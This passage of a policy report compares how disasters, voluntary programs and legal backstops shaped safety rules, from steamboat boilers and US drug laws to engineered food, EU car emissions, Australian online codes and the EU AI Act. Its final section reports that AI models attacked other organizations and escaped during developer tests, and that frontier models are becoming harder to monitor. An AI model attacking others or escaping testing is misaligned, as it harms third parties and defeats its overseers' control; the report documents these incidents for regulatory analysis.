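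By 1852 some of the people the law would regulate wanted it changed. Steamboat owners on the western rivers wanted the government to pay for inspections and supported licensing engineers. They also got rid of the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Skilled engineers wanted licensing because cheaper, barely trained men were taking their jobs. The weakness of the old system was also hard to deny. An 1848 House bill, reproduced by the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, would have paid witnesses a dollar each to certify that they had seen an inspection take place.

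The public had also seen more deaths. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the toll from boiler explosions at more than 700 in the eight months before the act. That seems too high, since most explosions happened on the western rivers, and Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 240 deaths there in all of 1852. But even that was more than twice the yearly average of the previous decade. So politics is probably the best explanation for the long wait, with the wider circulation of the research as a contributing cause.

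### Did the steamboat laws save lives?

John G. Burke's article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) gives the best-known account of these laws. He argued that public outcry, together with pressure from scientifically and technically knowledgeable people, gradually wore down the belief that an owner's "enlightened self-interest" would keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues replied that travel had been getting safer all along. They divided explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew traveled. Averaging their yearly figures, and multiplying them out to recover the number of deaths, gives this:

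| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 20 | 208 | about 90 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 | about 110 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 | about 70 |

After the 1838 act, deaths per mile of travel fell by more than half, but traffic grew so quickly that more people died each year. That explains how a letter in Scientific American could later describe disasters before the 1852 law as "constantly on the increase."

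Much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Boilermakers were getting better at their work, and a new kind of pump kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked, which was when most explosions occurred. Langlois and colleagues allowed for the existing trend and found no effect from the 1838 act but a large one from the 1852 act. From 1853 to 1860 the explosion rate was about 60% lower than the earlier trend predicted, though the gap shrank over those years. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only eight years of data after the law and the new pumps were spreading just before it. But the contrast between the two acts fits the idea that inspection helps only when the inspector has a real test to apply and no need to please the owner.

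Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the government's research may have improved safety more than its rules did. That is possible, but their statistical model does not measure research, so it cannot compare the two.

### Food chemists and the 1906 drug law

Harvey Wiley became chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture in 1883, and his staff published analyses of adulterated food over the next two decades. From 1902 he also fed borax, formaldehyde and other preservatives to groups of young male volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad. He compared each man's health before, during and after the doses. The experiments had no separate control group, but they drew wide public attention.

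More than a hundred food and drug bills failed in Congress before one succeeded. The Senate passed it in February 1906, the same month Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book. Disgust at the meatpacking plants Sinclair described helped get a bill through the House, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in June.

The food clauses owed a lot to Wiley. Congress assigned his bureau to examine samples and prohibited added ingredients that might make food harmful. It did not ban by name the preservatives he had fed to the Poison Squad, and a board of outside scientists later disagreed with him about one of them, sodium benzoate, which stayed legal. His results were good enough to justify a general rule but too contested to settle which preservatives it prohibited.

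The meatpacking scandal helps explain when the act passed, but the drug clauses came largely from other sources. Congress turned a voluntary standard into law by giving legal force to the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a book of drug standards that a private body had published since 1820. A maker could still depart from the book by stating the difference on the label. The act also required labels to disclose alcohol, opium, cocaine and several other substances, in response to magazine exposés of patent medicines. It did not require manufacturers to test medicines before selling them.

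### Elixir Sulfanilamide and proof of safety

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent. The company tested the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

Doctors in Tulsa reported the first deaths to the American Medical Association (AMA), whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison within days. Animal experiments at the University of Chicago confirmed the finding. Since 1905 the AMA had run a voluntary program in which drug makers could submit products to a council of experts, and those that passed could advertise in the association's journals. The council had not accepted the elixir, but it had no power to stop Massengill from selling it.

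The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost its entire field staff to recover the bottles. Selling a deadly medicine did not in itself violate the 1906 act, but the agency could seize the product because its label was false. The word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA could not legally have seized it.

Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 act since 1933. To support the new bill, the FDA had assembled an exhibition of harmful products that it could not remove from sale, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. The sections of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on cosmetics, medical devices and factory inspection came out of this work. The duty to show that a new drug was safe before selling it was added later. It was absent from the bill the Senate passed in March 1937,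 and the secretary of agriculture recommended it that November in his report on the elixir.

The disaster therefore seems to have led to the most important clause. Earlier testing still made that clause workable, because pharmacologists already knew how to test for poisons in animals and the AMA's council had decades of experience reviewing drugs before they reached doctors. The government's review favored the manufacturer by default, as review under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill on AI would. A drug company could start selling unless the FDA objected or extended the review period within 60 days.

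### Thalidomide and proof of effectiveness

The 1938 law helped protect Americans from the next major drug disaster. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the application, had been a student in the Chicago laboratory that investigated the elixir. She repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate, and each time the company had to submit more. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had comparatively few cases, mainly because the drug never went on general sale there.

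In July 1962, the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. By then Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, mainly over its prices, and his bill to require proof of effectiveness had been losing support. Congress passed a stronger version that October.

Yet thalidomide was an effective sedative that proved unsafe, so a duty to prove effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The effectiveness requirement came from Kefauver's hearings, where medical experts had testified that many drugs did little or nothing. Congress could require "adequate and well-controlled investigations" because the controlled clinical trial had become an established method since the 1940s. Of the five laws, this one fits Kingdon's theory most closely, since a solution developed for one problem passed because of another.

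Other clauses responded to thalidomide more directly. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed research, and many patients did not know that it was experimental. Congress tightened control over trials and generally required patients' consent. It also required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold, ending the rule that allowed sales unless the agency objected.

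The FDA was much better prepared to judge a drug's effectiveness than to handle the number of drugs it had to review. The effectiveness rule also applied to drugs cleared since 1938, and the agency had too few staff to reassess them. In 1966 it turned to panels organized by the National Academy of Sciences, which reviewed more than 3,000 products. The FDA then took many more years to act on their findings.

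### A disaster that led to no testing requirement

These histories are a biased sample, because they are famous for ending in a law. Anyone who studies only disasters that led to laws will find that preparation usually came first, but will not learn how often testers were ready when a disaster struck and Congress did nothing.

Dietary supplements are one such case. In 1989 contaminated supplements of L-tryptophan, an amino acid people took for insomnia and depression, caused an outbreak of a painful muscle and blood disorder. Health officials recorded more than 1,500 cases and over 30 deaths. The government was far better prepared than in 1937. Epidemiologists traced the illness to the supplement within weeks, and the FDA had been reviewing the safety of drugs before sale for half a century.

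Congress did not extend that kind of review to supplements. When the FDA proposed stricter regulation, manufacturers and their customers organized a huge letter-writing campaign against it. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 then let companies sell most supplements without first proving they were safe, and put the burden on the government to show that a product was dangerous. Companies had to notify the FDA before selling some new ingredients, but did not need its approval.

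Supplement users saw the FDA as a threat to products they liked, whereas few people in 1938 wanted to defend untested solvents in medicine. The FDA's competence may also have weakened the case for a new law. It could get L-tryptophan recalled under its existing powers, so it never had to tell Congress, as it had after the elixir, that its only legal ground for removing a poison from sale was one misleading word.

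## Genetically engineered food: a voluntary federal review that stayed voluntary

In 1992, the FDA chose a voluntary system for food from genetically engineered plants, whose genes scientists alter directly, for example by adding one from another species. Developers can show the agency their safety data before they sell such a food, and nearly all seem to have done so. More than thirty years later, they can still legally skip this step. This is the closest case to voluntary testing of AI models before release, and it counts against the expectation that a successful voluntary program will become mandatory.

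### What happens in a consultation

The FDA must approve a food additive before anyone sells it, but the law exempts substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. In its 1992 policy statement, the FDA presumed that genes transferred into a plant were GRAS. It also thought the proteins those genes produced would rarely need approval if they resembled substances people already ate. Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* explains that the agency judged a food by its characteristics and ignored the method that produced it. A federal court upheld the policy in 2000.

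The agency still expected developers to consult it, as food companies had usually done with new technologies. In 1996 it published consultation procedures that, by their own terms, do "not operate to bind FDA or the public".

 A consultation has four steps:

1. The developer meets FDA staff, early or late in the food's development, to work out which safety, nutritional and legal questions it raises.
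2. The developer runs its own tests and submits a summary. It covers the new genes, the substances they produce, any risk of poisoning or allergy, and how the food's nutrients compare with those of the ordinary variety.
3. FDA scientists read the summary and can ask for more data. They do not normally test the food themselves.
4. The agency sends a letter saying that it has no further questions.

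In its letter, the FDA repeats the developer's conclusion that the food is as safe as its conventional counterpart and reminds the developer that it is still legally responsible for safety. The letter is not an approval. Government AI evaluators do considerably more of their own checking than the FDA does in this review.

The FDA learned how to review an unfamiliar technology through the early consultations. Calgene, a California company, had engineered the Flavr Savr tomato using a gene that makes plant cells resistant to two antibiotics. The usual toxicology tests for additives did not fit this case well, so Calgene showed which DNA had entered the tomato, and how much of the resistance protein the tomato contained, with laboratory methods that food regulators had rarely seen. It also asked for formal approval of that protein as an additive, which the FDA granted in May 1994.

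By January 2001 the FDA had completed more than 45 consultations. It wrote in *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) that it believed every developer with an engineered food on the American market had consulted it first. The total passed 150 by the early 2020s. These figures are a better measure of participation than of how thorough the reviews were. A consumer group that examined 14 of the files in 2003 found cases in which a company had not supplied extra data that the agency wanted.

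Mandatory rules elsewhere probably explain much of the participation in the voluntary review. Developers generally needed the Agriculture Department's permission to grow an engineered crop outdoors, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to register any crop that produced its own pesticide. Important export markets also required approval. Developers therefore had to collect much of the safety data anyway, and grain traders had good reason to avoid a crop that regulators had not cleared.

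### The 2001 proposal

In late 1999 the FDA held three public meetings on engineered food and received more than 35,000 written comments. It heard no new scientific evidence against the foods already on sale. But some people doubted that companies would keep informing the agency, and others complained that it disclosed each consultation only at the end. The FDA expected developers to start using genes from a much wider range of organisms, which would make it more likely that a new food contained an unapproved additive.

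On January 18, 2001, the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before selling an engineered food. The agency would announce each notice when it arrived and, according to an FDA letter of March 2001, make an electronic copy public. It would then respond that it had no questions, that the notice did not provide an adequate basis for the developer's conclusion, or that it needed more time. Developers would not need the agency's approval. BioCentury's *FDA proposes new biotech food policies* (2001) reported that the proposal "formalizes the current voluntary system".

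Industry welcomed the proposed rule. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (2001) called the announcement "another milestone towards maintaining consumer confidence". The Food Marketing Institute, the supermarkets' trade group, endorsed the rule in *Proposed Pre-Market Notification Regulation for Bioengineered Foods* (2001).

The FDA extended the comment period on its proposed rule to May 2001 but never finalized the rule. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, later wrote to the health department about finalizing it, without success (CSPI's *Letter to HHS*). The FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* still describes the consultations as voluntary. In February 2024, the agency took the same approach to gene-edited plants and offered developers a shorter voluntary meeting for foods that raise fewer safety questions.

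In 2016, Congress passed a labeling law that requires manufacturers to disclose bioengineered ingredients but does not require anyone to check whether the food is safe. The law displaced state labeling laws, including one that had just taken effect in Vermont. After a court struck down parts of the Agriculture Department's labeling rules, the department planned to propose revised ones in August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

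### Why the FDA let the rule lapse

When the FDA proposed the rule in January 2001, it already believed that every developer was taking part. Full participation is the simplest explanation for why the rule later seemed needless, but it cannot by itself explain why the agency dropped it. The argument that existing law was enough has the same weakness, because the FDA could already seize unsafe food, seek an injunction or prosecute the seller when it made the proposal. Those powers are also of little use against a food the agency doesn't know about, and the notices would have closed that gap.

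Companies' public statements suggest that they were willing to accept a duty along with the reassurance of a federal review, though supporting such a mild rule was easy. Companies that already consulted would have lost almost nothing under the proposal and gained some protection from a careless competitor whose product might frighten shoppers away from all engineered food. They may have cared less about the rule once public attention moved on, but there is little sign that they blocked it.

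The absence of a disaster matters more. In September 2000, consumer groups announced that they had found StarLink, an engineered corn approved only for animal feed, in taco shells, which led to large recalls. Some people reported allergic reactions, but federal investigators who tested their blood found no evidence that the corn had caused them. The proposed rule would not have prevented the episode, because regulators already knew about StarLink but failed to keep it out of human food. In 2016 a National Academies committee found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

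The FDA published its proposal two days before President George W. Bush took office, and his administration was less inclined to add rules for business. The agency's legal authority may also have been uncertain, since the statute requires approval of additives but does not expressly require companies to notify the agency of a food that contains none. Most likely, the new administration had little desire to finish the rule, and full participation in the voluntary review made it easy to leave unfinished because nobody could point to a product that had escaped review.

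A successful voluntary program can therefore weaken the case for a mandate. Officials usually justify a rule by the difference it would make, and if every company already complies, the rule appears to add little but paperwork. But a future company might decide not to volunteer, which had worried some members of the public before the FDA made its proposal. High participation also weakens opposition to a mandate, because companies have already paid most of the cost. Whether a mandate follows then depends heavily on whether someone in power still wants one.

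### Programs that companies stayed away from

The EPA had the opposite experience with nanomaterials, which are materials engineered at roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a meter. Shrinking a familiar substance to that size can change how it behaves in the body. In January 2008 the agency asked companies to submit what they knew about the nanomaterials they made or used, and invited them to help develop new test data. By December, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, but only four participants had agreed to help develop new data. The EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market were missing from the submissions.

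The program ended in 2009, and its poor results gave supporters of compulsory reporting a strong argument. The EPA proposed a rule in 2015 and issued it in January 2017. It required companies to report existing information about their nanomaterials once, and to notify the agency before making certain new ones. Like the FDA's proposal, the rule required reporting but not new safety tests. The EPA also had an advantage unrelated to participation in the program, because the main chemicals law already let it demand such reports.

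The FDA's handling of GRAS substances offers a comparison. A company can decide for itself that an ingredient is GRAS, and since the late 1990s it has been able to notify the agency voluntarily of that decision. In 2011, researchers estimated that companies had made about 1,000 such decisions without telling the FDA. The agency now plans to make notices compulsory for the first time, but the plan announced in July 2026 covers only "certain uses of food substances" and leaves open questions about its legal authority, according to Venable's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* (2026). If the rule covered substances that engineered genes add to plants, it would revive part of the 2001 proposal.

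| Voluntary program | Participation | What happened to the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered-food consultations | Apparently every developer by 2001 | FDA proposed a duty to notify and never finished the rule |
| Carmakers' commitment on automatic braking | Companies with more than 99% of US sales | NHTSA refused a rule in 2017; Congress ordered one in 2021 |
| GRAS notices | About 1,000 decisions never reported, by one estimate | FDA planned a duty to notify in 2026 |
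| EPA nanomaterials program | About 10% of materials on the market | EPA required reporting in 2017 |

The pattern is suggestive, but four cases are too few to establish a rule. A similar British program for nanomaterials attracted only about a dozen submissions, yet Britain did not make reporting compulsory. Mandates are also slow to follow poor participation. The EPA needed eight years from the end of its program's first year, and the FDA has taken nearly three decades over GRAS notices. Still, the table should worry anyone who treats high participation as progress toward a law, including supporters of AI testing, in which several leading developers already take part.

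### When companies do just enough to avoid a law

Economists have modeled the possibility that companies restrain themselves in order to prevent regulation. The best-known version comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, and concerns pollution. It has three stages:

1. Companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none.
2. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organize and lobby for a law. If they do, the companies lobby against them, and the result determines any further cut.
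3. The companies decide how much to produce and sell it.

Consumers stay out of politics when the voluntary cut is worth at least as much to them as a stricter law, after they subtract the cost of winning it. If *v* is the voluntary cut, *m* the further cut a law would require, *c* the cost of lobbying and *F* the fixed cost of getting organized, the condition is:

U(*v*) ≥ U(*v* + *m*) − *c* − *F*

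U is the value consumers place on a given cut, allowing for higher prices. Companies find the smallest *v* that satisfies the condition and choose it if it is more profitable than doing nothing and fighting over a law. When organizing is very expensive, consumers will never lobby, so companies need not cut anything. As organizing becomes cheaper, companies have to offer larger cuts, and below some cost they may give up on voluntary cuts and fight. Companies can also forestall a law more easily if they can coordinate, since each would rather let its competitors pay for the cuts.

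Surprisingly, consumers as well as companies can gain when this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law is worth 100 to consumers and costs them 30 to win, leaving 70. Once companies have made a voluntary cut, consumers would start a fight for a law from a better position. They might win cuts worth 105 at a cost of only 25, leaving 80. Companies must then offer a voluntary cut worth at least 80 to keep consumers from seeking a law. Consumers end up 10 better off than if they had fought for a law at the start, although the pollution cut is smaller.

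Maxwell and colleagues prove this only if the effect of one side's lobbying doesn't depend too strongly on how much the other side lobbies, and if companies can't reverse the voluntary cut, for example because they have built it into their factories. Even then, they compare the result with the law that consumers would have won, which in the model is weaker than the best law for society. Voluntary cuts can end up even further from that ideal.

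The condition about reversing the cut matters most here. Automatic brakes stay in a car after it is sold, so the braking commitment fits the model fairly well. But a food developer that consults the FDA this year can skip the next consultation, and an AI developer can withdraw from voluntary testing. The model also assumes that consumers can observe what they are getting, but few people can judge how thorough a safety review was, let alone whether it missed a rare danger.

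The paper's evidence supports only part of the theory. Emissions of 17 toxic chemicals in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the cuts. The economists use membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and emissions per dollar of output were lower in states where a larger share of people were members. This suggests that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it does not show that their restraint stopped one from passing.

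The result looks less general in later models. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad 2017) finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant 2010) concludes that whether society gains depends on which policy instruments the regulator has. The basic explanation also fits engineered food poorly, because the companies publicly supported the rule they were supposedly trying to avoid.

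### Experiments on public support

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested crowding out directly. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programs and measured how much each group still wanted stricter government rules, such as a complete ban on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that harm bees. Fairly modest programs reduced demand for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. A 2017 version of the paper reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part. These results fit the experience of the FDA and NHTSA, whose voluntary programs each covered almost a whole industry.

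Other researchers have found much less crowding out. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the US population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste. Reading about the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for a law requiring customers to pay a refundable deposit on bottles. It improved the company's image but did not make the company's arguments for or against the law more persuasive.

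The second experiment used neonicotinoids, the insecticides for which the earlier work had found the strongest crowding out. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts to limit them were slightly more supportive of regulation than those who had not, by about 3 points out of 100. The effect seems to have been small because two reactions partly offset each other. People thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less. A separate pair of studies, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), also found that corporate action can raise support for legislation.

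Most of these experiments describe a single company's efforts, so they do not directly contradict a finding about whole industries. Kim and colleagues also repeated the industry-wide test and found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant result. The crowding-out effect is probably small among the general public.

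The public may be the wrong group to study, though. Many people who commented on engineered food wanted compulsory notices, but the decision was the FDA's. NHTSA, also a regulator, cited a voluntary program as a reason to refuse the braking rule. The newer experiments did not test regulators. Malhotra and colleagues included government officials, but answering a survey is very different from choosing which of an agency's unfinished rules to work on next.

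## Voluntary codes with a legal backstop in Europe and Australia

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the threat of a law restrains companies. That threat weakens when the public loses interest, as apparently happened with engineered food. A backstop, which is a legal power to impose binding rules if a voluntary arrangement fails a stated test, should last longer, and legislators can grant it while they are still paying attention. Backstops often accompany co-regulation, in which industry helps write the rules and a public authority approves, replaces or enforces them.

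A complete backstop has four parts:

1. A measurable target, so that outsiders can check whether companies have met it.
2. A deadline for meeting the target.
3. A named authority that decides whether the companies have failed.
4. A power, already in law, to impose binding rules after a failure.

### The European carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, roughly a quarter less than the 1995 average of about 185 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations accepted the same target for 2009. The promises were part of a strategy that also included better information for buyers and tax incentives for efficient cars, according to the Council of the EU (2008).

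Two parts of the backstop were sound. The target was a single number with a set date, and an official laboratory test could measure it. The Commission, the EU's executive, also monitored progress jointly with the industry. In a formal recommendation to ACEA, the European Commission (1999) added an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003.

But an EU recommendation is not binding. The Commission could threaten to propose a law if the carmakers fell short, but only the member states and the European Parliament could pass one. The target was also a collective average, so no company had promised a figure of its own, and a maker of heavy cars could hope that other companies would bring the average down.

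The industry missed the target. New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010), so carmakers had achieved about 70% of the promised cut. In earlier years the Commission had taken 0.7% off the measured figures, because the test procedure had changed after the carmakers made their promises. That correction is only about one gram here, but it shows that even a very simple target needs adjusting when the test changes, and AI evaluations change far more often than car emissions tests.

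The failure was visible years ahead. A European Parliament summary records that ACEA reached its interim target in 2000, three years early, and then stopped confirming in its progress reports that it would reach 140 grams. The Commission was still officially calling the target achievable when an anonymous source there told the trade publication Just Auto, in *Belgium*, that the carmakers would miss it. The source said this was common knowledge inside the Commission but "politically incorrect to say". Officials who have negotiated a voluntary agreement don't like to announce that it is failing, which is a reason to make somebody else responsible for reporting failure.

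The carmakers had some excuses, since customers were buying heavier and more powerful cars and ACEA had always said it would meet the target "mainly" through technology and related market changes. But according to the European Commission (1998), ACEA had also assumed it could succeed without extra tax measures, which makes it harder to blame governments for the shortfall.

The Commission proposed a binding regulation in December 2007, and the EU adopted it in April 2009. The regulation set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 and applied in full from 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay for every gram over that target on every car it sold. DieselNet's *EU* confirms that none of the three associations had reached 140 grams by its deadline.

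Average emissions fell by about 2.4 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, then roughly twice as fast between 2008 and 2015, to about 120 grams. This comparison overstates the regulation's effect, because emissions dropped by 5% in 2009 alone, partly due to the recession, and carmakers became much better at doing well in laboratory tests. By the mid-2010s new cars were using around 40% more fuel on the road than in the official test, compared with about 10% more in the early 2000s. Still, some of the gain was probably real, and the EU could have had it several years earlier if the Commission had been able to impose limits when the trouble first became obvious.

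### Australia's regulator refuses two codes

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 deals with a very different problem, harmful online material, but its backstop is much stronger. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, asks industry associations to draft a code for each section of the online industry. If a draft offers "appropriate community safeguards", she can register it, and it then binds every company in that section, including those that had no part in writing it. If it doesn't, she can write a binding standard herself without going back to parliament. Companies that keep breaking a code face fines of almost A$700,000 a day, according to Medianet (2023).

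The first eight codes covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. The associations submitted one of the most important drafts on March 31, 2023, according to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023). About two months later the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, announced that she had accepted the codes for social media, app stores, internet providers, hosting services and equipment makers, according to the Australian Government's *eSafety Commissioner makes decision on industry codes*.

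She refused two drafts. One covered "designated internet services", a broad category that includes most websites and apps as well as file storage such as Apple iCloud. The other covered messaging, dating sites and online games. eSafety said neither draft gave the community appropriate safeguards against illegal and harmful content. The main gap was that the drafts did not commit file-storage, email and some messaging services firmly enough to detecting known child abuse images.

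According to InnovationAus' *Online safety tsar rejects two industry codes*, Inman Grant reserved her decision on the search-engine code until the industry had dealt with generative AI, which search companies had started adding to their products. The draft was out of date before it could take effect, and she registered a revised version that September.

Replacing the two refused codes took longer. According to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*, the regulator registered the standards on June 21, 2024, almost 13 months after the refusals, and they came into effect on December 22, 2024. The five accepted codes had applied since December 2023, so the sections of the industry with the weakest drafts got an extra year without binding rules, even though the regulator had all the power she needed. The standards may have been unwelcome to those sections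 because they also reached some generative AI services. eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content* describes this reach, which possibly includes "nudify" apps that produce fake naked pictures.

A second round of codes, on pornography and other material unsuitable for children, went more smoothly. The commissioner registered three and asked for more safety commitments in the rest. She had registered those too by September 2025, according to *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025), presumably after getting enough of the commitments she wanted. She did not have to write any standards, perhaps because the industry had learned she was willing to refuse a code. But the second round dealt with different material and raised fewer questions about scanning private files, so this is only modest evidence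 that using a backstop once makes it more effective.

Australia's target of "appropriate community safeguards" was much vaguer than Europe's 140 grams per kilometer, but Australia got binding rules far faster. This suggests that a regulator with legal power matters more than a precise target.

### The EU AI Act makes the duty binding and the route voluntary

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models that could cause harm on a large scale carry what the act calls systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests designed to make them misbehave. They must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and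 protect the models from theft and attack. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market.

The act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from industry, researchers and advocacy groups. Verfassungsblog (2025) calls this procedure co-regulatory. A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the act. Other companies must prove compliance in some other way, which the European Commission expects to take more work and give less legal certainty. The act requires evaluation whether or not a company signs, whereas testing by the US institute is voluntary.

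Article 56 gave the code its own backstop. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had to judge whether the code covered the duties adequately. If the code was unfinished by August 2, 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose "common rules" instead, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August* explains. The Commission was not required to do so, because the act uses the word "may".

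The experts writing the EU's code for general-purpose AI developers were supposed to finish by May 2025 but missed the date, partly because of criticism from American tech companies and the Trump administration, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. In early July the heads of 46 large European companies asked the EU to postpone the act's duties for two years. The code came out on July 10, only 23 days before the deadline, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate. The EU kept the August date for the duties. A missing code would have been awkward for the Commission, but the duties would still have applied, so companies that wanted to escape them had to oppose the act rather than delay the code.

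Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both Meta and xAI remained subject to the act.

For the first year, the Commission supervised providers' duties but had no power to enforce them. The AI Office used the time to hold technical discussions with providers and build the staff and procedures it would need, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Access to models still depended partly on goodwill. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while the EU had none to Anthropic's Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants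 European Commission access to new model*. Supporters of incremental testing in the United States want a similar period of preparation, but the EU passed its mandate first, so the AI Office knew what it had to prepare for and by when.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

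The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper training-data summaries nor taken part in the informal discussions.

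According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under other parts of the act, a company may ignore a simple request. But a provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, and can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer.

Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic in October as recipients of information requests, along with several Chinese companies she did not identify, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both American companies had admitted that their models attacked other organizations during tests that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.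 If so, the legal power was useful almost immediately, because the office could ask again and expect an answer.

All the companies contacted about safety replied. On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had happened, which models were responsible, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, as the act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She described formal investigations as a possible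 next step (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

A legal duty to report therefore hasn't given the regulator a complete picture. Some lawyers also argue that the act doesn't cover these incidents, because it applies only to models on the market and these were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That is a generous reading of the act, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge it in court.

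Capacity is the other weak point. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' self-declarations, which the EU often cannot verify. Borak's (2026) *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have instead argued for industry-led standards developed alongside government oversight.

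### Speed and certainty compared

| Arrangement | What was voluntary | Speed | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European carmakers' commitment | The emissions cut itself | Law about four months after the target year; full effect in 2015 | Low, because the EU had to pass a new law |
| Australian online codes | Helping to write the rules | Standards about 13 months after refusal; in effect after almost 19 | High, because the regulator had the power and used it |
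| EU code of practice for AI | Signing the code | Duties in August 2025; enforcement a year later | High for the duties, still unproven for penalties |

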